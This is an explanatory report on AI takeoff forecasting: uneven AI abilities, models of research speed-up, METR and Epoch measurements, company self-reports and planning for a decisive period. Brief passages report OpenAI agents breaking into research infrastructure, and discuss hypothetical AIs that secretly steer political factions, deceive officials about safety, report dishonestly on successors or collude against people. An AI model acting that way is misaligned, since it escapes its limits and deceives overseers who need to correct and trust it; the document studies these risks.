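The weakest ability doesn't necessarily hold back this threshold, because an AI needs only one of several possible routes. Luuk gives three: something catastrophic may already exist with only a weak barrier around it, the decisive steps may all be digital, or the AI may have to invent a new physical technology. Suppose the digital route requires hacking, which reaches the necessary level in year 3, and persuasion, which reaches it in year 4. The physical route also requires laboratory skills, which arrive in year 7. AI could then overcome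 opposition in year 4 despite its poor laboratory skills.

If only abilities mattered, each route would be ready when its last required ability arrived, and the threshold would be reached when the first route was ready. But the date also depends on control and defences. Luuk stresses that intelligence has little effect without control, meaning the actions that an AI has the permissions and tools to carry out. People can also strengthen their defences. If AI helped them repair their software, hacking skills that would have been enough in year 3 might no longer be enough in year 4.

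### An example with abilities spread over four years

Suppose AI crosses each threshold once the abilities that threshold requires reach human level. If all of AI's abilities reach human level in year 5, every threshold falls in year 5. If they instead reach it at dates spread evenly from year 3 to year 7, the average date stays the same, but a threshold that needs only the earliest ability falls in year 3, and one that needs every ability falls in year 7.

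In the example so far, the abilities don't affect one another. But once AI can do AI research, it may speed up progress in everything else. If research is the first ability to arrive, in year 3, and makes later progress ten times faster, the remaining four years of progress take 0.4 years and full human parity comes in year 3.4. If research is the last ability to arrive, there is nothing left to speed up and parity comes in year 7.

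| Order in which abilities arrive | First ability at human level | Full human parity |
|---|---|---|
| All together | Year 5 | Year 5 |
| Spread out, research first | Year 3 | Year 3.4 |
| Spread out, research in the middle | Year 3 | Year 5.2 |
| Spread out, research last | Year 3 | Year 7 |

Uneven abilities can therefore bring full parity forward as well as delay it. With the tenfold speed-up in this example, they bring it forward if research reaches human level before about year 4.8. If research comes first, any speed-up greater than twofold is enough to get AI to full parity before year 5.

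AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* uses similar reasoning. It estimates how long people alone would take to get from one milestone to the next, then shortens that time according to how much AI speeds up the research. A factor of ten is not extreme in this debate, since Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* argues that automated AI research could probably fit a decade of human progress on algorithms into less than a year.

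### Where the example breaks

The least realistic assumption is that the speed-up arrives all at once. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, it builds up gradually. Suppose AI reaches human level at research first, but the speed-up grows steadily from none to tenfold over the remaining four years' worth of progress. That progress then takes about one year, and full parity comes in year 4 instead of year 3.4.

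The example also treats research as one ability, but research may depend on a skill that lags behind the others. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, concludes that AI already has what it needs to automate the engineering side of AI development. He is less sure that AI can produce original research ideas, but thinks it may if current trends continue. Suppose AI reaches human level at engineering in year 3 and at original ideas in year 6. If AI speeds up progress only once it has both abilities, the tenfold speed-up starts in year 6 and full parity comes in year 6.1.

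Partial automation weakens that result. If automating engineering alone doubles the pace of progress, the gap between engineering and original ideas shrinks from three years to a year and a half. AI then becomes able to produce original ideas in year 4.5 and reaches full parity in year 4.6, still earlier than if every ability had improved together.

Uneven abilities can delay full parity when the weak ability needs slow data from the real world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI to accelerate mathematics and computer science more than drug development or particle physics, which need slow or expensive experiments. Suppose research comes first, and the last ability still needs four years of work, two of which are physical trials that nobody can shorten. If the other two years shrink to 0.2, full parity comes in year 5.2, later than it would have with even abilities.

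Luuk's simulations show how slow tests limit even a very intelligent researcher. In them, an agent makes discoveries by testing ideas. It has some chance of picking the best idea available, and otherwise picks at random. If one idea in ten is good, an agent with a 90% chance of picking the best idea tests a good one 91% of the time, while an agent with a 10% chance does so 19% of the time. The better agent therefore makes discoveries almost five times as fast. As good ideas become rarer, its advantage grows toward a limit of nine times.

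In the physical version, each test takes a hundred times as long, so an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time to make all the available discoveries, compared with 9.4 in the digital version. These limits follow from Luuk's assumption that intelligence improves only the choice of test. A real AI might run many tests at once, replace some with simulations or learn more from each result. Cotra expects AI at the end of the research explosion to need far less data to learn a new skill, including skills for operating robots. If so, trials would delay full parity by less than two years, but some delay would remain wherever each trial takes months.

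### Where a research speed-up could come from

The tenfold speed-up in the example is only an assumption. In October 2026, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research group, published *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which models how much research an unevenly capable AI could do.

Many growth models treat research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace the best AI researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides AI research into complementary tasks, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can substitute for another. When σ is zero, the scarcest task alone determines output. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of automation.

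AI can then improve in two ways. *Capability*, written α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much AI produces on those tasks with each unit of computing power. The numbers of computers and human researchers stay fixed, so improving efficiency is like adding more AI researchers.

Imagine that AI labour became unlimited. People would all move to the tasks that AI couldn't do, and those tasks would limit the total. Compared with research by people alone, output could rise at most by a factor of

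(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

With σ at 0.61, this ceiling is about 5.9 when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 when it can do 90% of them. If tasks couldn't substitute for one another at all, the ceilings would be only 2 and 10.

With limited AI labour, output stays below the ceiling. The table gives results from Tadepalli's formula, again as multiples of what people would produce alone.

| AI labour, compared with the human researchers | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
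|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 1,000 times as much | 5.8 | 210 | 960 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 | 130,000 |

When people have to do half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises output only from 4.3 to 5.8. When AI labour is only ten times human labour, automating 99% of tasks instead of 90% adds almost nothing to output, because the same computers have to cover more tasks.

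For the year-3 example, the table also shows that AI could raise research output tenfold by doing about 59% of the tasks, if σ is 0.61 and AI labour is unlimited. So the research speed-up could begin well before AI matched people at every research task. But progress would rise by less than output, because parallel projects duplicate one another's work and ideas get harder to find.

### Two conditions for an explosion

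A software intelligence explosion requires AI to improve fast enough to outpace that growing difficulty. In Tadepalli's model, each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double both AI's efficiency and the ceiling that the remaining human tasks impose. In Tadepalli's terms, the efficiency returns and the capability returns must both exceed one.

Efficiency and capability can't make up for each other. If only efficiency improves quickly, AI does its tasks ever faster but still has to wait for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves quickly, AI has to cover more and more tasks without enough extra labour to do them. In the long run, the lower of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates.

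In this model, people always have some tasks left, but an explosion can still happen if their share of the tasks shrinks fast enough. AI's weakest research ability can therefore lag behind people's indefinitely, provided that it accounts for a smaller and smaller part of the work.

Tadepalli estimates both returns from recent trends. Efficiency has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and research staff at leading AI companies by about 2.4. Dividing the logarithm of the first factor by the logarithm of the second gives efficiency returns of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

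For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's measured time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software. The rest of the calculation depends on how research time divides between short and long tasks. In METR's set of tasks, each doubling of the horizon would let AI take over about 60% of the work that previously required people.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above one |
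|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |

The simulations draw 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and an explosion occurs in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improves fast enough but efficiency doesn't. The reverse happens in 7%, and neither improves fast enough in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to establish that probability. For example, the four estimates behind the efficiency figure range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year.

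On this evidence, the cost of running AI is more likely to prevent an explosion than limits on the range of tasks it can do. But the model leaves out researchers' need for computing power to run experiments, which may be one of the biggest obstacles. If AI chose research directions better than any human, the model would count this only as greater efficiency at that task, so it can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. It also doesn't cover what would happen if AI did all the research.

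For uneven AI, the most doubtful step is converting time horizons into a share of tasks. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task below a certain length and none above it, but real AI fails at some short tasks and succeeds at some long ones. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, the conditions in which AI does best. The capability returns of 3.45 may therefore be too high for research as a whole.

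Suppose a tenth of research work, perhaps the judging of unusual ideas, couldn't be automated, however long or short the tasks were. Research output could then reach at most about 370 times what people could do alone. The acceleration would eventually end, so strictly speaking there would be no software intelligence explosion. But output could still rise more than a hundredfold first, which might be enough for AI to cross several other thresholds. If tasks can't substitute for one another, the same weakness would limit output to ten times the human level.

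### Even abilities or specialised ones

Researchers disagree about whether more even abilities would make such an acceleration more likely. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. One of them, a startup founder, called uneven abilities "model spikiness" and gave creative writing as an example of a weak area. The founder thought that less spikiness might make rapid acceleration more likely, because models could then improve themselves in every way they needed to instead of getting stuck where they lacked competence.

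A research scientist at a leading AI company took nearly the opposite view, arguing that a model that is really good at coding is already almost very good at machine-learning research, and that a little more work would make it superhuman. Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently and finally makes discoveries. If they're right, a specialised AI is enough to reach the research threshold, and companies that concentrate on coding could get there sooner than those that try to make their models good at everything.

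Yet 15 participants distinguished between carrying out research and having the ideas for it, and they often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of both. A PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, so even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the important ones. The scientist who expected coding to lead to superhuman research said that a model must first be able to evaluate its own answers, after which human time would no longer limit progress.

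The 182 people Field and colleagues invited weren't a random sample, so the counts can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Participants at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had seen more of the latest systems, but they worked for organisations with an interest in optimistic forecasts.

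The founder and the scientist could both be right, because they may have different weaknesses in mind. Better judgement of research ideas could help AI research a great deal, even in a model that remained very bad at most other things, while better creative writing would probably help little. One participant from a large technology company said they would take an intelligence explosion more seriously if models got better at evaluating research ideas, including in areas where they hadn't trained on the papers.

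## What measurements show about acceleration so far

If a takeoff had begun by late 2026, measurements of AI progress should show some sign of it. Four signals matter most, though other causes can produce similar patterns.

| Signal | What a takeoff would produce | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of ability scores | Scores that rise faster and faster | A new training method or more chips |
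| Doubling time of time horizons | Doublings that keep getting shorter | A one-time change of pace |
| AI's share of AI research | A share that rises towards the whole | Handing over work that wasn't holding research back |
| Speed-up caused by AI | A speed-up that grows with each generation of models | Overestimates by the people who use AI |

How much AI speeds up research is the signal closest to the mechanism behind a takeoff. Suppose AI lets researchers make as much progress in a year as they would make in a year and a half without it. If the speed-up stays at that level, progress is faster than before but steady. In a takeoff, the speed-up would keep growing, perhaps to two years of progress per year and then four. This signal is also the hardest to measure, because no company runs a second research department without AI for comparison.

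### Time horizons

METR's time horizons come from more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of these tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model six times on every task, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and reads the horizon from that curve.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on a later update, puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months. Starting the trend in 2023 gives the 131 days that Tadepalli used. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a month of full-time work would take about two years at the seven-month rate and about one year at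 the three-and-a-half-month rate.

The shorter doubling time could be the beginning of a takeoff or a one-time speedup around 2024. Strong feedback would make the growth hyperbolic, with each doubling taking less time than the last. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a hyperbolic one. But that comparison covered only models released up to March 2025, before AI agents did much of the coding at AI companies.

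Since then, the best models have become too capable for the tasks. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, it gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least" 16 hours. METR added an early version of that model to its chart in May 2026, when it had no figures for the newer Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The chart could not have shown it if horizons had started to double every month that summer.

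Even below the ceiling, the trend may look smoother than it should. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR assumes a particular shape for the curve and has few long tasks. A new model that solves just one more of them will therefore almost certainly fall on the existing trend.

A single time horizon also hides how uneven a model's abilities are. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. AI also does substantially worse when METR judges its work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

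### A steeper slope since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of 37 benchmarks into one score, so it can keep rising after individual tests become too easy. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, a speedup of about 90%. It cautions that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI also found that time horizons began growing faster in October 2024, with a smaller speedup of 40%.

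AI's help with research is unlikely to have caused this change. The slope changed ten months before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Even at the time of that release, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, as Cunningham and colleagues note. A more likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models and the greater use of reinforcement learning. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. Companies put less effort into models without reasoning, which may explain part of that gap.

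The line has been roughly straight since the change. Strong feedback would have bent it upwards, but a recent bend would be hard to see. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1-mini a score of 137, with a 90% confidence interval from 133 to 138. If progress sped up from 14 to 21 points a year, the best model would be only 3.5 points above the old trend after six months, less than the 5-point width of that interval.

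In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd looked for an upturn in several kinds of data. The evidence for a gain on tasks that AI does on its own was a single data point, which an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute might explain. AI companies' revenue seemed to be accelerating, but only because of Anthropic, whose growth might slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI. Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough to speed up progress much.

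### What AI companies report about themselves

Benchmarks measure what AI can do, so evidence of how much it contributes to AI research has to come from inside the companies that build it. All the figures below are self-reported.

| Company | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI research work that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Code added per engineer per day | 2024 level | About 8 times as much by mid-2026 |
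| Anthropic | How often Claude beats human researchers at research decisions | 50%, models released in 2025 | 64%, Mythos Preview |
| OpenAI | Days of agent work per day of human work in research | Below 1 before June 2026 | 3.1 in mid-August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing used by coding agents | Level in early 2026 | 100 times as much by July 2026 |

Anthropic published the 26% figure in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The figure covers work done under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work. The share rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, which is very fast, but it measures who does the research, and the research might not go any faster as a result.

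In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The speed-up can be this small even though engineers add eight times as much code, because coding is only part of a project. Suppose coding used to take 40% of a project's time, and AI makes it eight times faster. The project then takes 65% of the original time, so it is only about one and a half times as fast.

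Surveys of a company's own staff are weak evidence of the speed-up. METR (2026) reviewed the case in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that its staff survey showed little about the level of risk. The problems included the sample size and Anthropic's framing, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

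OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own metrics, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

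OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to rise as fast as these figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will increasingly limit it. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI had also acquired much more computing power since 2025, so better agents may not be the only cause.

Deliberate pauses also make progress in 2026 harder to interpret. After OpenAI discovered in July that its agents had broken into its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service used for training, and computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply. Slower progress in the following months could therefore reflect safety measures rather than weak feedback.

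*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, the policy research centre where Toner works, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from companies, which can decide which figures to publish and when to stop, so outsiders have no consistent series to follow.

### Good engineering and poor judgement

One independent test shows more clearly which parts of research AI can do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' original authors, who had already spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

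Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional money for chips.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in to repair a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

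The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas similar to the authors', but they dropped the most ambitious ones after small, unconvincing tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, a conclusion the human reviewer called "a huge leap".

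The agents did not make good use of criticism either. Each could consult an AI reviewer, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts and never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, though both finished with more than half of their budget for running the model unspent.

This weakness might fade if AI can judge research better than it can produce it, because companies could then use its judgements as rewards in training. The AI reviewer rejected both papers, but both were poor, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether it recognised quality or would have rejected anything.

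A repeat of the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found a realistic dataset, which the earlier agent had mostly worked without, but it still made no new contribution and ran experiments too small to support firm conclusions.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic limits the model's abilities in AI research. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Kapoor and Narayanan, who reject AGI as a milestone, are on that team.

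It is also unclear how much progress at AI companies depends on research of this kind. Much of that progress may come from improving well-defined measures, such as the speed of a training run, and AI agents have already beaten human experts at improving some of them. The experiment is therefore better evidence against full automation of AI research than against a large speed-up.

OpenAI's data show a similar divide among its own researchers. Agents became more successful at tasks of several lengths between January and July 2026, but people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. An intervention could be anything from a small correction to a new research direction, so the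 count doesn't show how much human judgement the successes required.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

A large contribution from AI isn't enough for takeoff if its effect on the next generation of AI is too small. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how large it would have to be. Progress sustains its own acceleration in their model if

*r* × *e* × 6.5 > 1

Here *r*, the returns to research effort, is set to 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. AI gains 6.5 ECI points when software efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. The unknown is *e*, the proportional gain in research productivity from one more ECI point, which has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

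The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that Anthropic released alongside Claude Code. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have required roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and they conclude that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself.

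But an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If all of the gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. If the total gain was only twofold, each would have been worth 9% even on that assumption. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

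The threshold is also uncertain. One cited estimate puts software efficiency growth at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If the other numbers stay the same, *r* rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would exceed it. But the hundredfold increase in OpenAI's use of coding agents suggests that research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower *r* and raise the threshold. Tadepalli's calibration is similarly close to the boundary.

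Even a real acceleration could be temporary. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. The total cost would fall quickly at first, but it could only halve, even if that process became free. Progress would then slow until AI could help with the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. While it lasted, it would be hard to distinguish from the start of a takeoff.

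An acceleration might also be limited to work that computers can check, such as programming, mathematics and improving training software. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. They also think it could spread to other work, for example if a narrow system discovered a way for models to keep learning after training.

### Whether takeoff has begun

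In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". That month the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that AI's abilities had reached a higher level but weren't improving faster.

Amodei and Naam could both be right, because Amodei's claim is about who does the research and Naam's is about the pace. Anthropic's figures support Amodei's claim, although he runs the company. The straight line in Epoch AI's index since late 2024 supports Naam's. This steady pace is evidence against feedback strong enough to have already produced a large acceleration. It doesn't prove that AI contributes little, because without AI's help progress might have slowed as ideas became harder to find.

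The answer also depends on what counts as takeoff. In a 2025 online discussion, one commenter argued that takeoff had begun, because fairly general AI already outperformed most people in some areas and was making programmers and mathematicians more productive. In the commenter's view, earlier forecasters had treated takeoff as the step from AGI to superintelligence because they didn't expect abilities to be so uneven. AI can now do things they assumed would require AGI, but it still lacks other abilities an AGI would have.

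Another commenter replied that Christiano had expected AI to transform the world before it became incredibly powerful, and that this plainly hadn't happened. It still hadn't happened in 2026, judging by a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

AI research could accelerate long before most companies changed how they work, so the small effect on the economy doesn't show that takeoff hasn't begun. It does affect what kind of takeoff this would be. The second commenter doubted that takeoff had started, but thought that if it had, it was closer to what Christiano called "fast", because very powerful AI would be arriving in a world that earlier AI had barely changed.

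## Whether one period deserves special attention

Planners can decide which years matter most without deciding whether AI will have a distinct takeoff period. A period can be decisive even if its start and end are unclear, and it may be too late to influence a distinct takeoff by the time it begins.

The argument for giving the period around takeoff special attention is that choices made then would be unusually hard to reverse, people would have little time to make them, and AI labour that could work on safety and defence would suddenly be plentiful. If all three claims are true, planners should focus their preparations and money on that period.

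### The three premises

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give several examples of choices that would be hard to reverse. A group that used AI to seize a government might also control whatever superintelligence came later, so nobody could ask the superintelligence to undo the seizure. A country that built the first large industry in space could turn a brief technological lead into a lasting advantage in resources without attacking anyone.

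People also make lasting choices in ordinary years. The last major international agreement on outer space has survived almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, and the rules governments are now setting for autonomous weapons could shape later arsenals. But the countries that signed a treaty can still amend it, whereas nobody could vote out a regime with complete control of superintelligence. So the case for giving one period special attention is more convincing for the worst outcomes than for most decisions.

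In the same work, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that time would be short because they expect AI to bring about a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

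AI advisers could help people decide faster, but they can't speed up everything. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and it held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. Better advice wouldn't have shortened the notice period. Governments could waive some of these rules in an emergency, but they would have to arrange that beforehand.

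The premise that labour will be plentiful rests mostly on arithmetic. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could eventually run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. If it assigned 100,000 of them to safety, they would do more work in a month than a thousand people do in eight years. On these numbers, a foundation that funds safety research should save its money until the window opens.

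But the arithmetic depends on the AI researchers being good at safety work and doing it honestly. If a company can't yet tell whether its AI is trustworthy, it has little reason to trust that AI's report on its successor.

### Waiting for AI to become good at safety

Toner argues that uneven abilities make waiting risky. If all of AI's abilities rose together, it might make sense to wait until AI was good at safety research and then use it heavily. With uneven progress, AI could become excellent at hacking or AI research years before it was much use for safety. She advises working hard now to develop AI for safety research, biodefence and cyberdefence, in the hope that these become some of its strongest areas.

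Suppose AI automates AI research in year 3 but can't do good safety research until year 5. If AI makes progress ten times faster, developers would make twenty years' worth of ordinary progress in those two years, with no comparable help on safety. Early work that enabled AI to do good safety research by year 4 would cut this to ten years' worth.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest ways to do this, such as collecting specialised training data and writing well-defined research questions for AI to work on. They think gaining even a few months could be very valuable. Companies seem likely to automate cyberdefence anyway, because a computer can test whether a software repair works and customers will pay for it. If they do, early effort would matter less there than in safety research, where nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI's goals are safe.

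Toner calls her advice tentative. If general progress soon makes AI good at safety research anyway, much of the early work she recommends will have been unnecessary. But that loss is small compared with going through two years of rapid progress without AI's help on safety, so her advice makes sense even for someone who thinks jaggedness will probably fade.

### The point of no return

Help with safety is useful only while people can still act on it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project uses "point of no return" for the day we lose most of our ability to reduce the risk from AI, though he expects the loss of influence to be gradual. He argues that this point could easily come before AI noticeably speeds up world economic growth.

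His reason is that faster growth and loss of control are separate effects of AI. They depend on different abilities and follow them after different delays, so they need not happen at the same time. For example, replacing millions of workers requires AI that costs less than they do, but an AI that secretly guided a political faction could be worth a million dollars a day. Factories and new products also take years to build, while control can change hands quickly, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

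A dangerous AI whose makers had used a faulty safety method might not need to conquer anything, only to help persuade officials that the method had worked and that the critics were exaggerating. Kokotajlo also describes a route without any scheming AI, in which people use AI for persuasion and public debate deteriorates until society can no longer deal with the problem.

Kokotajlo offers European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, yet world economic growth didn't pick up strongly until around 1850. A commenter objected that growth was already unusual by 1700, since Britain's population had grown almost three times as fast over the previous two centuries as in the five centuries before that. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened the precedent. He also acknowledges that the point of no return could come years after growth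 accelerates.

Growth figures are a poor guide to when governments should act. If world output first doubled within a year in 2036, but the point of no return came in 2030, a government that waited for that doubling would act six years late. Kokotajlo would define the crucial period as the time leading up to the first major chance of reaching such a point. He would ask whether smaller failures gave warning during that time, how many projects were in the lead, and how worried people were. This definition ensures that the period is important, but nobody can find its end on a graph, and people might not notice when it had passed.

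### What needs an early start

The most dangerous period may also be a bad time to start preparing. Some people would focus on making superintelligence safe and then let it solve every other problem. In their reply to this view, MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait.

| Task | When to work on it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Searching by hand for new drugs | Mostly later | Better AI would soon outdo the early work |
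| Managing nanotechnology | Mostly later | It will probably arrive late, though a few experts would be useful now |
| Preventing people from seizing power with AI | Now | It could happen before superintelligence can help |
| Negotiating treaties and building institutions | Now | Both can take years, even with excellent advice |
| Making AI usable in government | Now | Purchasing and privacy rules could keep officials from using it when they need it |
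| Agreeing to share power between rivals | Now | Whoever wins the race will have no reason to agree |

The last row depends on nobody knowing who will win. A country may prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's power and resources to a one-in-five chance of all of them, because the gamble leaves it with nothing four times out of five. The United States and China could therefore both gain by agreeing to share before either has won, but after that the winner would only lose by sharing.

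Such a bargain would be hard to enforce, since a country with superintelligence might be able to break any promise it had made. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that new technology could make commitments binding, but the technology would have to exist, and both sides would have to trust it, before either had won.

Replacing leaders can also take a long time. Political terms usually last for years, and replacing a chief executive can take months or longer. An ordinary election or board appointment could therefore decide who controls superintelligence well before anyone knows this is at stake.

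Early preparation can also focus on the wrong problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that someone in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the next century would have missed many of its main developments. They therefore put much of their effort into measures that would help with almost any problem, such as better forecasting tools and officials who already know how to use AI.

### How quickly ability becomes effect

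The time left to prepare also depends on how soon new abilities have effects outside AI companies. Cotra and Narayanan debated this in April 2025 in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*

Narayanan argued that AI has to learn many jobs inside real organisations, where mistakes are expensive and customers don't want to be test subjects, so its effects would spread gradually. Cotra feared that companies would use AI almost entirely for research on AI and hardware and put little effort into other products. The resulting AI might learn new jobs from very few examples, and the public would encounter it without having had years to get used to weaker versions.

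Narayanan and Cotra were partly answering different questions. Narayanan was thinking about how long AI would take to replace the last job, which depends on the most cautious hospitals and law firms. Cotra was thinking about the first use of AI that does enormous harm, and criminals don't wait for regulatory approval. Both could be right, in which case most of the economy would still look normal when the worst danger arrived.

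Cotra tested the disagreement with a hypothetical randomised trial showing that AI could talk high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan said he would rather control the materials, for instance by screening orders, than stop AI development. But he accepted that some kind of pause could be justified if the evidence was strong and no freely available model could give the same help.

They disagreed more about how much warning people would get. Narayanan expected dangers to grow gradually, so society could build defences against weak versions first. He compared demanding costly action without any measurable warning sign to preparing for aliens who might land tomorrow. Cotra doubted that defences would keep up, because powerful AI systems with bad goals might cooperate against people instead of keeping one another in check.

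Cotra asked Narayanan whether he would think differently if AI inside companies quickly gained authority over broad areas of work, including purchasing and large sums of money. He said this would be very strong evidence and would change many of his views. Anthropic's figure for the research that Claude leads is some evidence of such a shift, but it covers only research, and people supervise the work. Cotra would worry less if AI needed huge amounts of data for each new job, because harms would then appear in smaller forms first. Both wanted companies to reveal more about how they use AI internally.

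### Three planning rules for one AI

Suppose that in year 1 AI is superhuman at breaking into computers but weak at long-term planning. In year 3 it takes over most AI research. In year 5 it becomes good at long-term planning, and its maker declares it AGI. Planners could use any of three rules to decide when to act.

| Rule | Planners first act in | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a declared AGI | Year 5 | Four years of possible cyberattacks and two years of faster AI research |
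| Watch for automated AI research | Year 3 | Two years of possible cyberattacks |
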